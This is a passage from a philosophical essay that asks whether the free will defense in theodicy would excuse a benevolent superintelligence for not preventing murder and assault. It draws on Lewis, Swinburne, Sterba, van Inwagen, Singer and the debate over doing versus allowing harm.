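Nora can have libertarian free will as long as nothing before her choices settles them. To be significantly free in Plantinga's sense, she must also be able to choose between right and wrong, which she does several times a day. Michael Tooley, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the problem of evil, points out that people could have libertarian free will without the power to torture and murder one another. On this bounded-range reply to the free will defense, freedom requires some opportunity to do wrong, but not the opportunity to do the worst wrongs.

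Human power to harm is already limited. Nobody can torture a person for a thousand years or kill by wishing, and nobody thinks this makes us less free. Lewis similarly says that God leaves us free to stand or walk, but not to fly.

Lewis also shows that Plantinga's definition of significant freedom is easy to satisfy. Christians believe that some thoughts are wicked, such as a diatribe against God composed silently over an hour. God could therefore control all behaviour, leave thoughts free, and still give everyone plenty of significant freedom. Other momentous choices involve no wrong at all. Lewis imagines a splendid painting that has slowly become covered in dirt and is now splendid in a different way. Whoever decides whether to clean it must give up one beautiful thing for another. Anyone who uses freedom to explain why God permits actual murders has to hold that these kinds of freedom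 are not enough, and Lewis adds that they would do well to say why.

### Stalin in a playpen

The most promising explanation is that a choice matters more when more depends on it. Lewis asks why God didn't put Stalin in a "playpen," where, as under Boër's reform, nothing he freely did would have hurt anyone. Lewis answers that Stalin's freedom would have been much less significant there, because the well-being of millions would not have depended on his choices.

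Lewis offers Christians one possible explanation of why the value of someone's freedom should depend on how much is at stake, though he doesn't know whether it should appeal to them. Christians believe that everything good depends at every moment on God's will to continue existing. Much that was good depended on Stalin's will in the same way, so he had a small share of the power that makes God what he is. Even if this explanation works for God, a superintelligence has no obvious reason to want dictators to resemble God.

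Lewis then imagines God's reply to a prisoner who prays for release from the Gulag. God refuses, because if he would free the prisoner whenever Stalin didn't, Stalin would not decide the prisoner's fate. Lewis is unsure about this reply but inclined to think it neither absurd nor monstrous.

But this argument compares a world where millions of lives are at stake with a world where nothing is at stake. A world without murder and torture is between the two. A Stalin who could not have anyone killed could still confiscate farms, censor newspapers and ruin the careers of people he disliked. He would find it harder to rule, since people obey dictators partly from fear of death. A defender of the freedom argument would have to count that as a loss, though it might be worth accepting.

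Lewis also asks why we should not do as God does and leave victims to their fates. One answer is that we have to consider how to use our own freedom. The philosopher John Bishop suggested that God's protection would put the wrongdoer in too much of a playpen, whereas fallible humans doing their best would still leave the wrongdoer with significant enough freedom. A superintelligence that never failed would be closer to God's position than to ours, so Bishop's answer might count against its protecting people from every wrong. The answer has much less force against protecting them only from murder and torture, because wrongdoers would still be free to commit all other wrongs.

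Lewis could not answer one remaining question. When we protect someone from an attacker, we give no weight to the reduced significance of the attacker's freedom, rather than treating it as a small loss that the victim's safety outweighs. If a detective who arrests a would-be murderer is right not to regret this loss at all, it is hard to see why a superintelligence should give it great weight.

### Withholding freedom only when someone would misuse it

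Limiting the range of possible wrongs takes the same powers from everyone all the time. Lewis also considers a policy he calls selective freedom, in which God leaves people free only when he knows they won't do wrong. If God knows what everyone would freely do, as Molinists believe, selective freedom seems to let him create free people who never do evil, in which case Plantinga's defense fails.

The policy could still be useless if the facts about people's choices followed an odd pattern. Suppose a man would do evil on the first day he was left free, and on no other. If God withheld his freedom on Monday, Tuesday would become the first day, and God could prevent the evil only by never leaving him free. Lewis admits this pattern is consistent, but he finds it far less plausible that it could hold among people on isolated islands, where events on one island have no ordinary way of affecting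 another.

He then considers five objections to selective freedom:

- It deceives people, who will often think they are free when they are not. Lewis replies that God could tell them about the policy.
- It is unfair, because God should treat like cases alike. But the cases are not alike if one person would do wrong and the other wouldn't.
- Augustine wrote that a runaway horse is better than a stone that stays put because it can't move, so perhaps even a misused freedom is better than none. Lewis asks his readers to think of the victims beneath the horse's hooves.
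- God would have to manage people's lives in great detail, which Bishop thinks would spoil any loving relationship between them and God. Lewis doesn't dispute this, but notes that it appeals to a larger value than freedom.
- Freedom that people have only when they won't misuse it is bogus. Lewis considers this the strongest objection. He concludes that we don't know whether it succeeds, because that depends on how God foresees choices.

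A fixed, public limit on what people can do avoids most of these difficulties. Nora knows about the limit, it applies to everyone, and the superintelligence doesn't need to predict or steer her choices. But the limit also takes the power to kill from people who would never have killed anyone. Whether they lose much depends on whether it is good to have a terrible power and not use it, as Swinburne thinks.

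### Whether a limit defeats itself

Swinburne thinks God must set a limit, though he says it isn't obvious where. So he disagrees with the bounded-range reply only about how high the limit should be.

He sets it high mainly because responsibility shrinks as the range of possible harm shrinks. This is true, but Nora keeps most of her responsibility, as Tom would if a superintelligence stopped him only from locking Ben up. She still decides whether her father is clean, whether anyone talks to him and whether he spends his last years frightened. If she has never thought of smothering him, the power to do it adds little to what she gives him. It adds more for a worn-out carer who has stood over the bed with a pillow and decided not to use it.

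Another objection is that if a superintelligence prevented murder, beatings would become the worst crimes, people would find them as intolerable as we find murder, and the superintelligence would come under pressure to prevent them too, and so on down to insults. But a world in which a beating is the worst crime is better than one in which murder is, however its inhabitants feel about it. We don't regret the end of smallpox just because some other disease then became the worst. Preventing murder also doesn't commit the superintelligence to preventing insults, since an insult does little harm and preventing all of them would mean controlling everything anyone says.

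This objection also conflicts with the one about shrinking responsibility. If the worst wrong people can commit always feels as serious as murder does now, choices in the safer world would feel as serious as ours, and people would lose little. If seriousness depends on the actual harm, people would lose some responsibility, but beatings would not really take murder's place.

If people could not kill, some would no doubt do the worst thing they still could. A man who wanted his brother dead might burn down his brother's barn. But robbery and kidnapping would become harder, because they rely on the threat to kill, which nobody would believe.

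### Whether the limit is arbitrary

Suppose Nora stops feeding her father. Withholding one meal is neglect, and starving him to death is murder. The superintelligence has to step in at some point between the two, but whichever day it chooses, stepping in a day later might have worked equally well.

Van Inwagen (1988), in *The Magnitude, Duration, and Distribution of Evil*, considers a sceptic's similar question about why God doesn't eliminate all but the minimum evil that his plan requires. Van Inwagen answers that there is probably no minimum, just as there is no minimum height for an impressively tall prophet. A $25 parking fine can be just even if $24.99 would deter people equally well, and a ten-year sentence needn't be cruel even if a day less would have served the same purpose. If God had to reduce evil whenever slightly less would do, he would have to keep reducing it until there was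 none. Van Inwagen supposes that a world without evil wouldn't serve God's purposes, so this requirement must be mistaken.

He later applied the same reasoning to horrors. According to a summary in the Gifford Archives, he suggested that horrendous evils teach people what it means to be separated from God, and that there is no exact minimum number of them that would teach this lesson. God may therefore have to draw an arbitrary line between the horrors he prevents and those he allows.

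If this reasoning is sound, a superintelligence may also draw an arbitrary line. Rescuing Nora's father on the second day rather than the third is no more objectionable than setting the fine at $25. Anyone who rejects a limit on harm because it could have been slightly different would also have to reject most laws, including speed limits and the age of consent.

Van Inwagen acknowledges, however, that this reasoning excuses only small differences. If a $25 fine would serve the purpose, a $5,000 fine would be wrong. He also imagines an age of evil that lasts twenty years and contains a few dozen broken bones and about twenty very bad cases of influenza. If that would have served God's ends as well as actual history does, he writes, allowing actual history would be too enormous a wrong to describe. He concludes that a theodicy must explain what the actual amount of evil contributes, and he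 looks for that explanation in God's plan to reunite people with God. A superintelligence has no such plan, so it would need another explanation of why a world without murder would not be enough.

### A model of the best limit

These arguments suggest that the value of responsibility and the harm people do both increase as the limit rises, but at different rates. A simple model shows what this would imply.

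Let *h* be the worst harm the superintelligence allows, on a scale from 0, where nobody can hurt anyone, to 9, where people can do everything they can do now. Suppose the value of responsibility is 32√*h*, which rises more and more slowly as *h* increases, and the expected harm is *h*², which rises faster and faster. The numbers are invented, and both quantities are in the same arbitrary units.

| Worst harm allowed | Value of responsibility | Expected harm | Value minus harm |
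|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| 9 | 96 | 81 | 15 |

Raising the limit adds responsibility at the rate 16/√*h* and harm at the rate 2*h*. When the limit is 1, these rates are 16 and 2, so raising it further is worthwhile. When it is 9, they are about 5 and 18, so lowering it is worthwhile. The best limit is 4, where both rates are 8. More generally, the best limit is between none and all whenever the first small step up adds more responsibility than harm and the last adds more harm than responsibility. Morgan Luck, who has written about a friendly superintelligence, calls a related idea optimal freedom.

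Responsibility probably does rise more slowly towards the top of the scale. Someone who can help, rob, humiliate or abandon you already controls much of how your life goes, and the power to kill you adds less to their responsibility than those powers did. But Swinburne could reply that the power to kill brings a responsibility of a different order, so that responsibility rises steeply again at the end of the scale.

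It is also uncertain whether expected harm rises ever faster. Killing is far worse than stealing and can't be undone, but it is also much rarer, and expected harm depends on both how bad an act is and how often people do it. The result also depends on the numbers chosen. If responsibility were four times as valuable as the model assumes, the best limit would be above 9, and the superintelligence should prevent nothing. So the model makes a best limit short of total freedom plausible, but it can't show that murder is beyond that limit. For that, we need some idea of how much harm the power to kill does.

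### What the power to kill costs

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that there were about 458,000 intentional homicides in 2021, more than in most years. The UN estimates that 78,000 women and girls were killed in 2025, 19 percent of all victims, according to Arab News' *Five women killed each hour by relatives in 2025* (2026). That implies about 410,000 victims in all, and the figures CBS News reported for 2024 imply about the same. UNODC counts a killing if it was unlawful and the killer meant to kill or seriously injure someone, which includes terrorism but not self-defence, according to Our World in Data's *Homicides*.

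In a world of about 8.2 billion people, 410,000 homicides a year give each person an average annual risk of 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000. A UN study reported by allAfrica (2026) found a similar rate of 5.2 per 100,000 for 2023. At 1 in 20,000 a year, the chance of being murdered over seventy years is about 1 in 290.

Suppose that each victim loses forty years of life. This is an assumption, but the result doesn't change much if it is somewhat wrong. The calculation is then as follows:

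1. Forty years is about 14,600 days.
2. A 1 in 20,000 chance of losing 14,600 days is an expected loss of 0.73 days, or about 17 and a half hours.
3. So the power to kill must be worth at least 17 and a half hours of life a year to the average person, or it costs more than it is worth.

If victims lose thirty years each, the figure is about 13 hours, and if they lose fifty, about 22. All these figures underestimate the full harm, because they leave out torture, bereavement, the fear of being killed, the injuries of people who survive, and everything people spend on protecting themselves.

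Each year, about 410,000 murder victims lose the rest of their lives, about forty years each, and the other 8.2 billion people lose no time. The average loss is 17 and a half hours per person, less than many people spend in traffic, because the calculation spreads each victim's forty years over 20,000 people. Some people might think 17 and a half hours a year is a reasonable amount to give up to live in a world where people have the power to kill one another, but nobody's actual loss is 17 and a half hours.

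In a hypothetical town of 20,000 people, one resident is murdered every year. A superintelligence could stop the murders, but it allows them so that the other 19,999 residents can keep the power to murder, which almost none of them will ever want to use. If each of them benefits slightly, the combined benefits might outweigh the loss of forty years of life, but it doesn't follow that the superintelligence has the right to let the victim die for them. Adding up the benefits treats the town as one person who gives up a little time for something worth having, but one resident loses their life and the others get the benefits. Swinburne recognises this problem, since he requires that God have the right to let the victim suffer as well as that the good outweigh the harm. The total also leaves out the freedom that the victim loses by dying.

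A good reply is that people often accept a small risk of death for a modest benefit, and we don't think it wrong to let them. Everyone who drives takes such a risk, and a government that builds a road knows that someone will probably die on it. If small benefits to many people could never justify a few deaths, we couldn't justify building roads. Perhaps the residents would likewise agree to the risk of murder before anyone knew who the victim would be.

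But drivers would give up a great deal to keep their cars, and probably few people would give up even an hour a year to keep the power to murder. Many of the people at risk also can't benefit from that power. According to Global Issues' *Homicide a bigger killer than armed conflict and terrorism combined* (2023), 71,600 of the homicide victims in 2021 were children, some presumably too young to have had serious responsibility for anyone.

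The risk is not spread evenly among adults either. Global Issues reports that men made up 81 percent of victims in 2021, while women made up 54 percent of those who died in killings at home. In a city where the murder rate is ten times the world average, each resident's expected loss is about a week of life every year. Residents there lose ten times as much life as the average person because people have the power to kill, though they have no more of that power themselves.

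## The police officer who watches an assault: whose freedom is protected

Ruth Hale, a police officer, sees a man called Victor kicking a student, Sam, who is lying on the pavement. She has a partner with her, and Victor is unarmed. She could stop him in seconds, but she stands and watches until he gets tired and goes home. She later tells a disciplinary hearing that Victor is a free and responsible person, and that stopping him would have taken a serious moral choice away from him.

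No hearing would accept this. Officers sometimes have good reasons to wait. Hale might have been alone against five men, or an arrest might have ruined an operation that would save more people. But those are reasons of safety, and Hale's only reason was Victor's freedom to go on kicking Sam. It wouldn't help her to say that she had weighed that freedom against Sam's injuries and found the decision close. People who want the police to respect freedom are thinking of searches without a warrant or arrests for political opinions. They don't think an attacker's freedom to finish the attack deserves any of that respect.

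Hale took an oath and draws a salary, unlike God or a superintelligence. But parents aren't hired either, and the excuse sounds no better coming from them. Sterba (2023), in *Forty Contributors*, gives the example of a teenager about to hit his younger brother with a hammer to settle a score. Good parents stop him if they can. Sterba adds that parents who would do this for any of their children make the children's freedom more equal. Neither brother can then use a hammer on the other.

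### Freedom on both sides

Sterba spent twelve years in a religious order and left just before he would have taken his final vows. He became an atheist much later, after accepting a grant to apply ethics and political philosophy to the problem of evil. His resulting book, *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019), argues that the God of traditional theism could not coexist with all the evil in the world.

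Sterba argues that there is freedom on both sides of an assault, whereas defenders of the freedom argument usually describe a choice between respecting freedom and preventing harm. While Victor is kicking him, Sam can't stand up, catch his train or do anything else he had planned, so either Sam or Victor will lose some freedom whatever Hale does. Sterba calls the attacker's freedom one that "no one should have", whereas everyone should have freedom from assault. A just state therefore restricts the attacker's freedom to protect the victim's.

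Sterba's argument doesn't depend on how much freedom is worth compared with suffering. A believer can answer Ekstrom by saying that she undervalues free will, but Sterba could grant that freedom matters more than any amount of pain and still ask why Victor's freedom should matter more than Sam's.

Oliveira (2022), in *Defending the Free Will Defense*, criticises the argument but first sets it out carefully. In outline, it goes as follows.

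1. Some decisions about whether to stop a person are choices between two people's freedoms, and nobody can protect both.
2. In some of these cases, such as assault, one freedom clearly matters more than the other.
3. Throughout history, the freedom that matters less has often won, as it did wherever people kept slaves.
4. If God exists, he could have protected the more important freedom in those cases, and he did not.
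5. So the value of freedom can't justify God in permitting those evils, because stopping them would have meant more of the freedom that matters and less evil.

Sterba's example of a single case is the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student whom two men beat and left to die in Wyoming in 1998. He sees no way the killers' freedom could make up for the freedom Shepard lost.

Sterba applies the same reasoning to poverty. The rich want to be free to spend their surplus on luxuries, and the poor want to be free to take what they need to live. He thinks the freedom of the poor matters more, and concludes that most societies have never distributed freedom justly. A superintelligence that accepted this would have to redistribute wealth as well as stop assaults. But Oliveira points out that the argument against the free will defense doesn't need the claim about poverty. A superintelligence could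 likewise be sure about Sam's case before it had decided whether to redistribute wealth.

### The Pauline Principle

A believer could say that God permits assaults for the sake of a good other than freedom, such as courage, compassion or forgiveness. Sterba answers with the Pauline Principle, named after the apostle Paul, which says that we should never do evil so that good may come of it. He takes it to cover permitting evil as well as doing it, though whether letting harm happen is as bad as causing it is a separate question. He allows exceptions for evils that are trivial, easy to repair, or the only way to prevent a far greater harm to innocent people.

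From this principle Sterba derives three requirements, which Mariña (2022), in *Is There a Right to Hope That God Exists?*, quotes in full. They concern the significant consequences of immoral actions, and especially the horrendous ones. Put more simply, they are:

1. Prevent such consequences when you can easily do so without violating anyone's rights.
2. Do not permit them simply to give other people goods that they would morally prefer not to have.
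3. Do not permit them in order to give the victims goods to which they have no right, when there are countless unobjectionable ways of providing those goods.

The requirement about other people's goods does not let Hale stand by so that a nurse can show Sam compassion or so that Victor can repent. A decent nurse would rather that nobody had kicked Sam, and Sterba (2021), in *Sixteen Contributors*, argues that even wrongdoers, if they truly repented, would always wish that God had stopped them. Nor should Hale stand by because the beating would make Sam braver, since Sam could also become braver by learning to climb.

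Hasker tested the requirement to prevent harm with a dictator who starts a war, loses it and ends up in his palace with an angry mob outside. He asked whether anyone who could easily fly the dictator to a life of luxury would have to do it. Sterba replied that the requirement covers what the dictator set out to do to others, not the justified punishment his own people impose on him. So a superintelligence that protected someone from an assault would not have to protect the attacker from arrest.

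Mariña thinks the principle is too vague to support so much. Her example is doctors in Texas who delay treating a woman in a dangerous pregnancy while the fetus still has a heartbeat, reasoning that an abortion would be doing evil for the sake of good. To avoid such results, one has to say exactly what counts as evil. She suggests reading the principle as Kant's rule that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. This resolves the doctors' case, but it hardly helps Hale, whose excuse for leaving Sam on the ground is that Sam's beating gives Victor something to choose about.

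Sterba's argument applies to a superintelligence more directly than most of the literature does, because it concerns what God owes to people who already exist. Sterba thinks God has no obligation to people before creating them, and that God's duty to protect them comes from the needs they have once they exist. A superintelligence would start out among billions of people with such needs.

### Whether Sterba has changed the subject

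In a special issue of the journal *Religions*, forty contributors discussed whether Sterba's argument succeeds. According to the reprint, *Do We Now Have a Logical Argument from Evil?* (2024), their replies led him to change the argument in several ways, but he kept its conclusion.

Oliveira, who is not a theist either, thinks Sterba misunderstands Plantinga's term "significant freedom". Plantinga meant the freedom to choose between right and wrong. Sterba means the freedoms that a just state would protect, such as freedom from assault, and says that these are some of the freedoms Plantinga has in mind. But being free from a harm is not a power to choose anything. In Oliveira's view, to say that Sam lacks freedom from assault is just to say that Sam is assaulted, and Plantinga had already counted assaults among the evils.

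This is fair if Sam recovers. Even on the pavement he can choose between right and wrong, for example if Victor demands a friend's address. It is less fair if Sam dies, because he will never make another choice on earth. If Hale had stepped in, Victor would have lost only the chance to finish this one attack. So when the victim dies, Sterba can accept Plantinga's sense of "significant freedom" and still say that standing by destroys more of it than it protects, unless people go on making moral choices after death.

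Oliveira also objects that Sterba compares single freedoms, whereas Plantinga compares whole worlds. Stopping one crime changes the situations other people later face, and therefore what they choose. It is logically possible that people's free choices follow a pattern in which every rescue God could have made would have led to a worse world. Oliveira thinks Lewis made the same mistake when he imagined God's reply to the prisoner in the Gulag.

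This may save Plantinga's defense, which needs only a possibility. But Oliveira believes Plantinga's premises are false, and he says he isn't claiming that we should expect rescues to make things worse. That leaves Hale with little to tell the hearing. She could say that nobody can prove Sam's rescue wouldn't have led to a disaster, but the same is true of every rescue she makes. A superintelligence would predict the effects better than she can. If it predicted that a rescue would do good, the mere possibility of a bad result would not be a reason to hold back.

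### Freedom that no attacker can take away

Mariña argues that Sterba confuses political freedom with autonomy, by which she means the capacity to value what is right and good above everything else. Her example comes from Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon describes a just man who loses everything, including his reputation, and is put on the rack and has his eyes gouged out. If he still loves justice for its own sake, his torturers have not diminished his autonomy. She thinks people need this kind of freedom for their moral development, and that nobody can take it from them by violence, even by killing them.

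If so, Victor has left Sam the freedom that matters most. But Hale would also have left Victor that freedom if she had pulled him away. Sterba makes this point in the book, writing that if inner freedom were the only kind at issue, God could have prevented all the evil in the world without interfering with that freedom.

Mariña answers that Sterba has ignored the possibility that people must suffer to develop their autonomy. She suggests that terrible experiences may be the only way for a soul to learn what it values, and that a series of lives might give both the torturer and the victim time to put things right. This is a different defence, because it justifies Sam's suffering by his own growth rather than by Victor's freedom. It also can't excuse Hale. Mariña agrees that it is reprehensible for parents to let their child suffer to build its character, since they don't know what the child's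 soul needs. She thinks God may do it because he knows the heart, loves perfectly and can make sure that everyone eventually reaches fulfilment. A superintelligence might know Sam's mind better than his parents do, but it couldn't bring him to fulfilment if he died on the pavement.

Cheryl Chen objects that if people have libertarian free will, more of them might choose to do wrong in a world where God always prevented the worst results. Sterba grants that this is possible, though unlikely, but denies that it would make the world worse. He says only Nazis would prefer the real history to one in which Hitler had even more followers, who spent long hours planning to exterminate the Jews but never managed to carry out any of it.

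Suppose that everybody became a would-be murderer under God's protection. Sterba replies that this would only reveal what they were already like. That doesn't follow, because people whom new circumstances would corrupt aren't corrupt yet. But he doesn't need the claim, because a country where people kept trying to kill one another and failing would be unpleasant but still better than one where they succeeded.

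Marilie Coetsee shares Hasker's worry that people whose attempts at the worst crimes always failed would eventually be unable to choose them. Sterba replies that an ideally just and powerful state might have the same effect, and that good people would not complain that it went too far. He adds that existing states mostly leave bad thoughts alone and concentrate on the last stage of a crime, when someone is about to take away another person's freedom. If Hale had stopped Victor, he would still have been free to hate Sam.

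### Parents who are not in the room

Mark Johnston offers a better excuse for God than Hale's. In his example, as Sterba describes it, the parents of a sixteen-year-old reasonably decide not to supervise him closely. The boy buys a baseball bat and beats a schoolmate so badly that the schoolmate's mind never recovers, while a teacher who could have intervened looks on. Johnston says the teacher permitted the beating, but the parents permitted only a life without constant supervision. He thinks God is more like the parents, because when God creates free beings, nothing has yet settled how they will choose.

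Sterba agrees about the parents, then asks us to imagine them standing next to the teacher as the bat comes down. If they do nothing, they are even more negligent than the teacher, because he is their son. Sterba thinks God is always in this position, because God knows about the attack when it happens, whatever he knew at the creation. A superintelligence that has foreseen Victor's attack is in the same position.

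A superintelligence could avoid knowing by choosing not to look. People have good reasons to want privacy, and a superintelligence that monitored nobody would resemble Johnston's parents. But if it looked away in order to let attackers act freely, it would be more like parents who leave the house because they can see what their son is about to do. It might instead bind itself in advance never to interfere. In Sterba's reply to Johnston, a rebellious spirit asks God why he did not commit himself at the creation to limiting the harm the spirit could do to others, since he knew it might turn to evil. Victims could ask the superintelligence, and whoever designed it, the same question.

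### The people who might have helped

Other people besides Hale could have helped Sam. A shopkeeper across the road heard him shouting, and a woman watched from a window with her phone in her hand. Swinburne has an argument about such bystanders that doesn't depend on the value of Victor's freedom.

In his discussion of pain, Swinburne says that the pain of a fire is useful because it makes people escape, but people who are too weak or paralysed to escape feel it too. He argues that if they felt nothing, and others knew this, it would matter much less whether anyone pulled them out or prevented fires in the first place. He compares this to a thief who tells himself that "it's all insured" and so has less reason not to steal. More generally, if God normally helped the helpless whenever other people failed to, people would stop taking the trouble. Swinburne thinks this would be rational, because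 they would know that more powerful help was always available. Parents would also lose the serious responsibility of caring for their children if somebody always rescued the neglected ones.

The comparison with insurance weakens his argument. Insurance makes a theft less serious for the victim, and it has made neighbours less necessary. Farmers once needed the whole village to rebuild a burned barn, and the village probably lost something when they could turn to an insurer instead. But nobody wants to ban insurance or disband the fire brigade to give neighbours more chances to be generous. The chance to help Sam is valuable mainly because Sam needs help, so it would be strange to keep him in need just to preserve that chance.

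Swinburne would agree that Hale may not stand by during the assault, since he thinks only God has the right to let such things happen for the sake of other people's responsibility. He also predicts that people would do less to help each other if they could rely on someone else to step in, and this may be wrong. A mother pulls her son back from the kerb without asking whether the driver would have braked, and people visit friends in hospital even though the nurses are looking after them well.

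### Police or a greater power

Human help can also reduce responsibility. Swinburne recognised that social workers reduce parents' responsibility for their children, but he adds that this responsibility would still rest with human beings, though with a wider group of them. This suggests judging a superintelligence by whether its help would leave people responsible for one another, as police help does.

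Citizens still have a great deal to do when there is a police force. Officers usually arrive after an attack has begun, so what the shopkeeper does in the first few minutes may decide whether Sam lives. The police also depend on people like the woman at the window to call them and give evidence. The superintelligence supposed here would always arrive in time and would need no witnesses. In this respect it is like Swinburne's greater power.

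Sterba hoped to keep bystanders responsible by having God leave part of the harm in place when they do nothing, as in his story of the abducted boy. He adds that a bystander would gradually notice the pattern, because whenever she tried to help and fell short, God would make up the difference. Sterba changed his requirements to allow for this, and the third, as he quotes it in 2023, mentions only horrendous consequences. But he also says he would argue that God should prevent the merely significant ones as well. It is easy to see why, since otherwise the boy is left terrified so that a stranger can have something to be responsible for.

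A superintelligence wouldn't need to leave anyone frightened. Since it foresees most attacks, it could phone the shopkeeper before Victor threw a punch, ask him to go outside, and stop Victor itself only if the shopkeeper refused or was in danger. If the shopkeeper went, he would have helped keep Sam safe, and Sam would have someone to sit with afterwards. If he refused, Sam would be no worse off, but the shopkeeper would know he had been asked and had stayed behind the counter. Swinburne would object, correctly, that the shopkeeper's decision no longer settles whether Sam gets hurt, but the shopkeeper loses nothing else.

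The police are also answerable to the people they protect. Citizens pay for them, elect the legislators who write the laws, and can get rid of a chief who does the job badly. Whether a superintelligence would be answerable in this way depends on who decided that it should protect people. A town that hires a lifeguard meets its responsibility for swimmers by doing so. If citizens decided in the same way to have a superintelligence stop assaults, they would be protecting one another.

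A remark by Swinburne supports this. As human control grows, he writes, evils that used to be natural become moral ones, because people could have prevented them. One of his examples is mass starvation in Africa that relief agencies had warned governments about. By the same reasoning, once people could have every assault stopped, they would share the blame for each one they chose to allow. The woman at the window would then be responsible for Sam and, in a small way, for strangers in cities she has never visited.

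If the superintelligence decided for itself what to prevent, responsibility would no longer rest with humans. Janusz Salamon defends God on a similar ground. According to Sterba, Salamon holds that God has given humanity collective sovereignty over its world, which is possible only if God never prevents any evil in it. Sterba replies that when one person does something horrendous to another, the two are not exercising sovereignty together, because one is suppressing the other's freedom. For example, Victor's decision to kick Sam is not one that he and Sam make together.

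People do, however, decide together what to do about kicking, and practically every country has made it a crime. A superintelligence that stopped Victor would be carrying out a decision his own society had already made. This is much harder to say when the government is the attacker. The state had put the prisoners in the Gulag, and a superintelligence that waited for the state's permission would have left them there. Opening the gates would have overruled the only authority in the country, but it would not have taken away the prisoners' share in collective sovereignty, because they had none.

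## The rescuer who pays nothing: doing harm and allowing it

Ruth Hale had sworn to protect people like Sam, but a superintelligence might never have promised anyone anything. If it owes Sam help, it may owe it only as one stranger to another. The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known example of such a duty in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). A man walking past a shallow pond sees a small child drowning. He can wade in and pull the child out if he is willing to muddy his clothes, and nearly everyone thinks he must. Singer argued that this is because people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He concluded that people in rich countries should give far more to famine relief than they do.

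Many people accept the example but resist the conclusion, because one person's time and money would run out long before the need did. Suppose instead that the rescuer is never tired, busy, in danger or short of means, and can attend to every pond in the world at once. Two children are drowning. Ella slipped off the bank. Max's uncle, who will inherit if Max dies, is holding him under. The rescuer could save both, so what could excuse it for letting either drown?

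### Doing harm and allowing it

One answer is that the rescuer isn't drowning anybody. Most people think it is harder to justify doing harm than allowing it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* surveys attempts to explain why. The British philosopher Philippa Foot drew the distinction by how an agent relates to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. An agent does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by removing an obstacle to it or failing to stop it. The uncle does harm to Max, and a rescuer that only watches allows it.

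Foot based the moral difference between doing harm and allowing it on rights. She thought it generally takes more to justify violating a negative right, which is a right against interference, than a positive right, which is a right to help. On her view, a judge may not frame and execute an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill five people, because he would be killing one person to avoid letting five die.

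Warren Quinn argued that negative rights should come first because my body is mine only if my say over it can prevail against other people's greater needs. If others could injure me whenever they stood to gain more than I would lose, my body would belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't show what is special about negative rights. Fiona Woollard has tried to fill this gap by arguing that our bodies and belongings are ours only if we are protected from other people's intrusions and from having their needs dictate how we use what we own. She concludes that we need both a rule against doing harm and a permission to allow it.

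Critics have attacked the distinction in two ways. James Rachels imagined that Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who came to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan thinks this conclusion is too quick, since a factor can matter in one pair of cases and not in another. He objects instead that nobody can say what the distinction is. It doesn't work to say that an agent merely allows a harm if it would have happened even if the agent had never existed. A new king who refuses food to his starving younger brother only lets him die, yet the brother would have inherited the throne and lived if the king had never existed. If the test is instead whether the harm would have happened had the agent reacted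 differently, every case of letting someone drown becomes a case of doing harm.

Philosophers still dispute whether allowing harm is easier to justify than doing it. Even if Foot, Quinn and Woollard are right that it is, this does little to excuse a rescuer who loses nothing by helping. Allowing harm still needs a justification when someone has a claim to be helped, and Quinn adds that letting someone die without justification can be as bad as killing someone without justification. Woollard permits people to allow harm so that they keep control of their bodies and belongings, but saving Ella would take nothing from this rescuer that it could use for anything else.

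Frances Kamm has considered how such arguments apply to machines. A rule against harming people that rests on the victim's moral status applies to a machine as much as to a person, but a rule that rests on the agent's own point of view might not apply to a machine that has no experiences. If she is right, a superintelligence without experiences could have the full duty not to harm people but only part of the permission humans have to stand by.

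### Excuses that don't depend on cost

The philosopher Peter Unger (1996) examines many of the reasons people give for ignoring distant suffering when they would save a child in front of them, such as that other people could help, that it is the government's job, and that the misery never ends. The table sorts these and some other excuses by whether they still hold when rescue requires no sacrifice.

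| Excuse | What it depends on | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| I was tired, busy or afraid | Cost to the rescuer | No |
| I can't save everyone | Limited means | No |
| Somebody else, or the government, should do it | Who should bear the burden | No, if nobody else is doing it |
| There will always be more to save | The burden's never ending | No |
| My life is my own | The rescuer's say over its own life | Barely |
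| The victim didn't want help | The victim's say over his or her life | Yes, for competent adults |
| Helping might cause something worse | The effects on others | Only with evidence |
| I would have interfered with the wrongdoer | A duty not to interfere | Disputed |

A person's claim to a life of their own doesn't depend only on how much they would sacrifice by helping. In 3:16 AM's *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard grants that she has a moral reason to run a marathon for a life-saving charity, and that the training might on balance make her healthier and happier. Yet nobody thinks they may demand that she justify not running. Running would take time she could spend on other things, though, whereas a rescuer that can be at every pond gives up nothing. And even if a benevolent agent were permitted to let Ella drown, it wouldn't want to.

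The victim's wishes matter much more. Quinn argues that people have a say over their own bodies, and that includes a swimmer who knows the water is cold and wants to be left alone. This gives a superintelligence a reason to let adults take risks with their own lives, but no reason to ignore Ella or Max.

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, we should do as little as possible, because anything we do may lead to harm in the distant future. A superintelligence that rescued millions of people would set off a vast number of such consequences. Charlotte Unruh's reply depends on whether an act raises anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. Pulling Ella out greatly lowers her risk and does not foreseeably raise anyone else's.

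### A duty not to interfere

The remaining excuse applies only to Max. Reitan (2000), in *Does the Argument From Evil Assume a Consequentialist Morality?*, points out that most discussions of evil ask whether some greater good makes up for it, which is the wrong question if some moral rules hold whatever the results. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to save someone from a murderer, although he considered murder much worse than lying. If interfering with a person's free will were wrong in the same way, a perfectly good being would let an evil happen rather than interfere, even if nothing good came of it. Reitan doesn't claim that such a rule exists, only that anyone making the argument from evil has to rule it out.

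In *A Deontological Theodicy?*, Reitan (2014) proposes two principles that together would give God a duty to allow wrongs for the sake of responsibility. Swinburne asks whether God has a right to allow them but never whether God has a duty to, an oversight that Reitan calls "Swinburne's Lapse."

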